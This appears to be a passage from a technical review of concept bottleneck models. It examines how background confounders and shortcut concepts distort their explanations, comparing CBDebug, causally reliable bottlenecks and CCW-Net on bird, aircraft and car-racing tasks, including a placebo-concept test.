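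On the bird photographs, the average correlation between the concepts predicted from the photograph and those predicted from the species rose from 0.406 to 0.508 with the correction. For the ten colour concepts with the largest gaps, it rose from 0.283 to 0.389. Some improvement is expected because the corrected model trains on the species averages. The corrected model's top five guesses included the correct species for 49.3% of photographs, up from 39.5%. It also kept more of its accuracy than the uncorrected model when the team removed the lowest-ranked concepts and retrained the label predictor. But concept labels that contain only information about the species should make the species easier to predict, even if the predictors use the wrong part of the photograph.

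### When the background goes with the species

The correction fails when the confounder is related to the label. Suppose annotators overstate "green back" by 0.3 in forest photographs, and the true value is 0.1 for two species. If half the photographs of each species come from forests, both averages are 0.25, so the error is the same for both. But if one species always appears in forests and the other always at sea, the averages are 0.4 and 0.1, and the full 0.3 error looks like a difference between the species.

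The diagnostic would miss this too. If every species has its own background, the background adds no information beyond the species, so it doesn't help the photograph predict the concepts any better than the species does.

Koh and colleagues built such a case, called TravelingBirds. They cut the birds out and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as forest paths or coffee shops, then exchanged the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network misidentified the species in 63% of the test photographs. The bottlenecks misidentified 48% to 50%, compared with 20% to 24% on the original photographs. They did better because several species share each concept, so each concept appears against several backgrounds. But they still got about 8 of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph, up from about 4 on the originals.

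Bahadori and Heckerman didn't test their method on these pictures, but its first step, averaging the concept labels within each species, would leave the labels unchanged because every bird of a species already has the same ones. Training on those labels would still encourage the model to use the background.

The same problem arises with bicycles and cars if busy streets make both more common. With "bicycle" as the label, the corrected target for "car" is 0.9 in every photograph with a bicycle and 0.1 in all others. A perfect bicycle detector would match these targets exactly. The explanation would then credit "car" with 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 even in a photograph of a bicycle on an empty road.

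### Removing a named shortcut

If the background is among the concepts, a reviewer can remove it. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) shows that this is not enough, because the remaining concepts may still carry information about the background, and the model may have learned too little about the birds to classify them without it.

Their method, CBDebug, treats the concepts that the reviewer removes as observed confounders:

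1. Use the model's own concept scores to measure how strongly each removed concept appears in each training photograph.
2. Weight the photographs so that these scores no longer predict the label.
3. Mix images of the removed concepts into photographs with low weights, without changing their labels, and retrain.

For step 2, they shuffle the labels and train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of score and label from shuffled ones. If the classifier gives a pair probability $\eta$ of being shuffled, the pair gets a weight of $\eta/(1-\eta)$. Suppose a reviewer removes "car" from the bicycle model. Photographs with both objects make up 45% of the real data but 25% of the shuffled data, so each should get a weight of 25/45 = 0.56. Photographs with only one of the two should get 25/5 = 5. After weighting, cars are equally common with and without bicycles.

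One test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The table shows the accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background, averaged over six people's choices of what to remove. PIP-Net represents concepts with image patches, while Post-hoc CBM uses short descriptions.

| | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
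| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

After ordinary retraining, the model still relied on the shortcut, but through other concepts. With "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake" removed, it used "water" for waterbirds, and it replaced "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo" for land birds. CBDebug's top concepts all described birds. The 51.9% result for Post-hoc CBM had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

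However, CBDebug retrains only the label predictor for Post-hoc CBM, so a detector for "hooked seabird beak" that partly responds to the sea will keep doing so. The weights also depend on the removed concepts' scores, so they can't correct for a shortcut that no concept on the list captures.

Another approach is to decide in advance which concepts may influence which others. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, arrange the concepts in a causal graph, which they learn from data and refine with a language model. The model predicts each concept, including the label, from its direct causes. They tested this on images of handwritten digits. All the odd digits were green in training, and all the even ones were green in the test. The graph correctly had no arrow from colour to whether a digit is odd. Every model still failed the test,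 because the part that predicts concepts from the image had learned to rely on colour. When the team supplied the correct digit, the causal model's accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model, because the graph had kept colour out of the label prediction.

They also simulated a hiring decision based on celebrity photographs, in which attractiveness affects the decision only through a concept called "Qualified". With "Qualified" held fixed, changing "Attractive" had a causal concept effect of exactly 0 in their model, compared with 12 to 22 percentage points in the ordinary bottlenecks. The effect is zero because the graph has no path from "Attractive" to the decision except through "Qualified". This result covers only changes to the predicted concept. The model also computes the weights of each equation from the photograph, so a more attractive face could still change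 the decision through those weights.

### How much of the effect goes through absent concepts

Even accurate concept predictions can give a misleading explanation. Suppose a bottleneck predicts that a bird has a crest and no red feathers. If the number for "red feathers" is 0.02 instead of 0, and the label predictor gives it a large weight, the output may depend on a concept that the explanation lists as absent.

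Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, designed CCW-Net (Causal Concept Wrapper Network) to prevent this. It adds new layers to a trained network, which stays fixed. An encoder turns the network's last activations into one vector per concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode how it appears, such as how sharp a turn is. An attention layer then computes the output from these vectors. It has no constant terms in its projections, so a vector of length zero adds nothing. (It still takes up some of the attention, which changes the weight of the other vectors.)

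Three additional training losses are meant to align the concepts with their effects. Let $h(M)$ be the output for the concept vectors $M$, $h(0)$ the output when all vectors are zero, and $\Delta_j$ the change from $h(0)$ when only concept $j$ is switched on. $Y$ is the correct output, and $M^{(j)}$ is $M$ with concept $j$ flipped to present, using a vector from a separate generative model. For one example, the losses are

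$$L_{\text{necessity}} = \sum_{j\ \text{absent}} \lVert h(M^{(j)}) - h(M) \rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{sufficiency}} = \Big\lVert h(0) + \sum_{j\ \text{present}} \Delta_j - Y \Big\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{independence}} = \Big\lVert h(M) - h(0) - \sum_j \Delta_j \Big\rVert^2$$

The necessity loss penalises any effect of switching on an absent concept. The sufficiency loss requires the present concepts to produce the correct output, and the independence loss requires the concepts' contributions to add up. An optional fourth loss stops a few of the present concepts from producing the whole effect.

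These requirements can conflict. Suppose two concepts occur in every combination and add $a$ and $b$ to the output. Independence requires the output to be $a + b$ above the baseline when both are present. Necessity requires the output to stay at $a$ above the baseline when the second concept is switched on and only the first was present, so $b = 0$. By the same argument, $a = 0$. The conflict is less direct in the two tasks where the team used these losses, because some concepts, such as climbing and diving, exclude each other.

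### Estimating each concept's share

The first task is to fly an aircraft behind another one. Its four concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive, and exactly two are present at a time. To estimate the shares, Rountree and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take two groups of test inputs that differ in one concept, such as lead pursuit with a climb and lead pursuit with a dive.
2. For a given input, find similar inputs in both groups.
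3. Start with concept vectors from the climbing group and replace them with vectors from the diving group. Treat "climb" and "dive" as a pair and replace the other vectors one at a time.
4. Record how much each replacement changes the output, averaged over inputs and over all possible orders.

A concept's share is the size of its average change divided by the sum for all concepts:

$$\rho_j = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{IE}_j \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \mathrm{IE}_k \rVert}$$

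For the aircraft, $\mathrm{IE}_j$ uses only comparisons in which concept $j$'s own label stays the same. The share of "lead pursuit" therefore measures how much its vector changes the output when a climb becomes a dive. It does not measure the effect of lead pursuit itself. The share would be undefined if every concept were a plain 0 or 1.

The bird photographs offered too few comparisons of this kind, so the team instead set each concept to absent in turn and measured how much the output changed. The table shows the total share of the concepts that were present. The earlier model is CW-Net (a similar wrapper with one number per concept) for the aircraft and a car-racing game, and a standard concept bottleneck for the birds.

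| Task | Share if all concepts counted equally | Earlier model | CCW-Net without the extra losses | CCW-Net with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 50% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Car racing | 33% | 33.1% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Birds | 6% | 41.6% | 91.3% | not tested |

Most of the improvement comes from the architecture. On the aircraft task, it accounts for 38 of the 44.5 percentage points and the losses for about 6. Adding the losses to CW-Net raised its share only from 50.0% to 51.7%.

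The bird result is weaker evidence against the standard bottleneck than it looks. A photograph has about 7 present concepts and 105 absent ones, so the average present concept had about ten times the effect of the average absent one. The two models' concept accuracies, 97.7% and 99.6%, correspond to about 2.6 and 0.4 wrong concepts per photograph, and each concept that a model wrongly detects adds to the absent concepts' share of the effect. Concept prediction had a training weight of 0.01 in the standard bottleneck and 1 in CCW-Net, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture. CCW-Net's underlying network had also trained on about 80% of the test photographs, which may have raised its concept accuracy.

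The higher shares can come with larger errors. In the car-racing game, the version of CCW-Net in the table uses one number per concept, and its squared error was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net. A version with 16 numbers per concept reduced the error to 0.0025, but the present concept's share fell to 75.3%. On the aircraft task, going from 16 numbers to one raised the error from 0.123 to 0.412. The 16-number vectors must therefore carry a lot of useful information beyond whether each concept is present, and this information isn't guaranteed to fit the concept's name.

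Concept accuracy is a poor guide to these shares. When the team made 10% of the aircraft labels wrong, accuracy on lead and lag pursuit fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%, but the present concepts' share fell from 97.3% to 71.6%.

### When absence is evidence

Rountree and colleagues hold that absent concepts should have no effect, but in the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues studied, the absence of a bone spur is a good reason to predict mild arthritis. Suppose a model starts from a severity of 0 and adds 2 for a spur. For a healthy knee, setting "spur" to absent changes nothing, and setting it to present raises the severity by 2. If we renamed the concept "no spur", it would be present in the healthy knee, and removing it would raise the severity by 2. Whether the effect belongs to a present or an absent concept therefore depends partly on how the concept is named.

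The necessity loss would penalise this model for changing its diagnosis when a spur is added to a healthy knee. This would also interfere with a main use of bottlenecks, in which a doctor adds a finding the model missed and expects the diagnosis to change.

The team's measure of shares is easier to defend. If an absent concept's vector is exactly zero in every input, it gets a share of zero, even if the concept's presence would change the output. A large share for absent concepts therefore shows that their vectors still vary and affect the output. In the car-racing game, "straight" accounted for about 25% of the effect during turns. Its absence can't explain this share, because "straight" was absent from both the left and right turns in the comparison, so its number must have carried some other information.

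### A placebo concept

In a harder test, reported in the appendix, the team added a placebo concept to the list as a negative control. The placebo carried 36.2% of the effect in the aircraft model, compared with 20% for an equal split among five concepts. In the car-racing game it carried 34.6%, compared with 25% for an equal split. The main text says that CCW-Net "degrades gracefully" when the list of concepts is wrong, but discusses only removed and merged concepts.

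In a smaller aircraft model, the placebo carried 98.2% of the effect without the extra losses and 28.2% with them. Both versions flew about equally well and predicted the real concepts with about 96% accuracy or better, so neither measure revealed the problem.

The estimates may well be right about the vectors, because training can make any vector carry information that helps with the task, whatever the vector's name, and the output then depends on it. That dependence does not show that the named concept matters. In the same small model without a placebo, "climb" carried 32% to 35% of the effect when it was present and "dive" 24% to 26%, about as much as the placebo.
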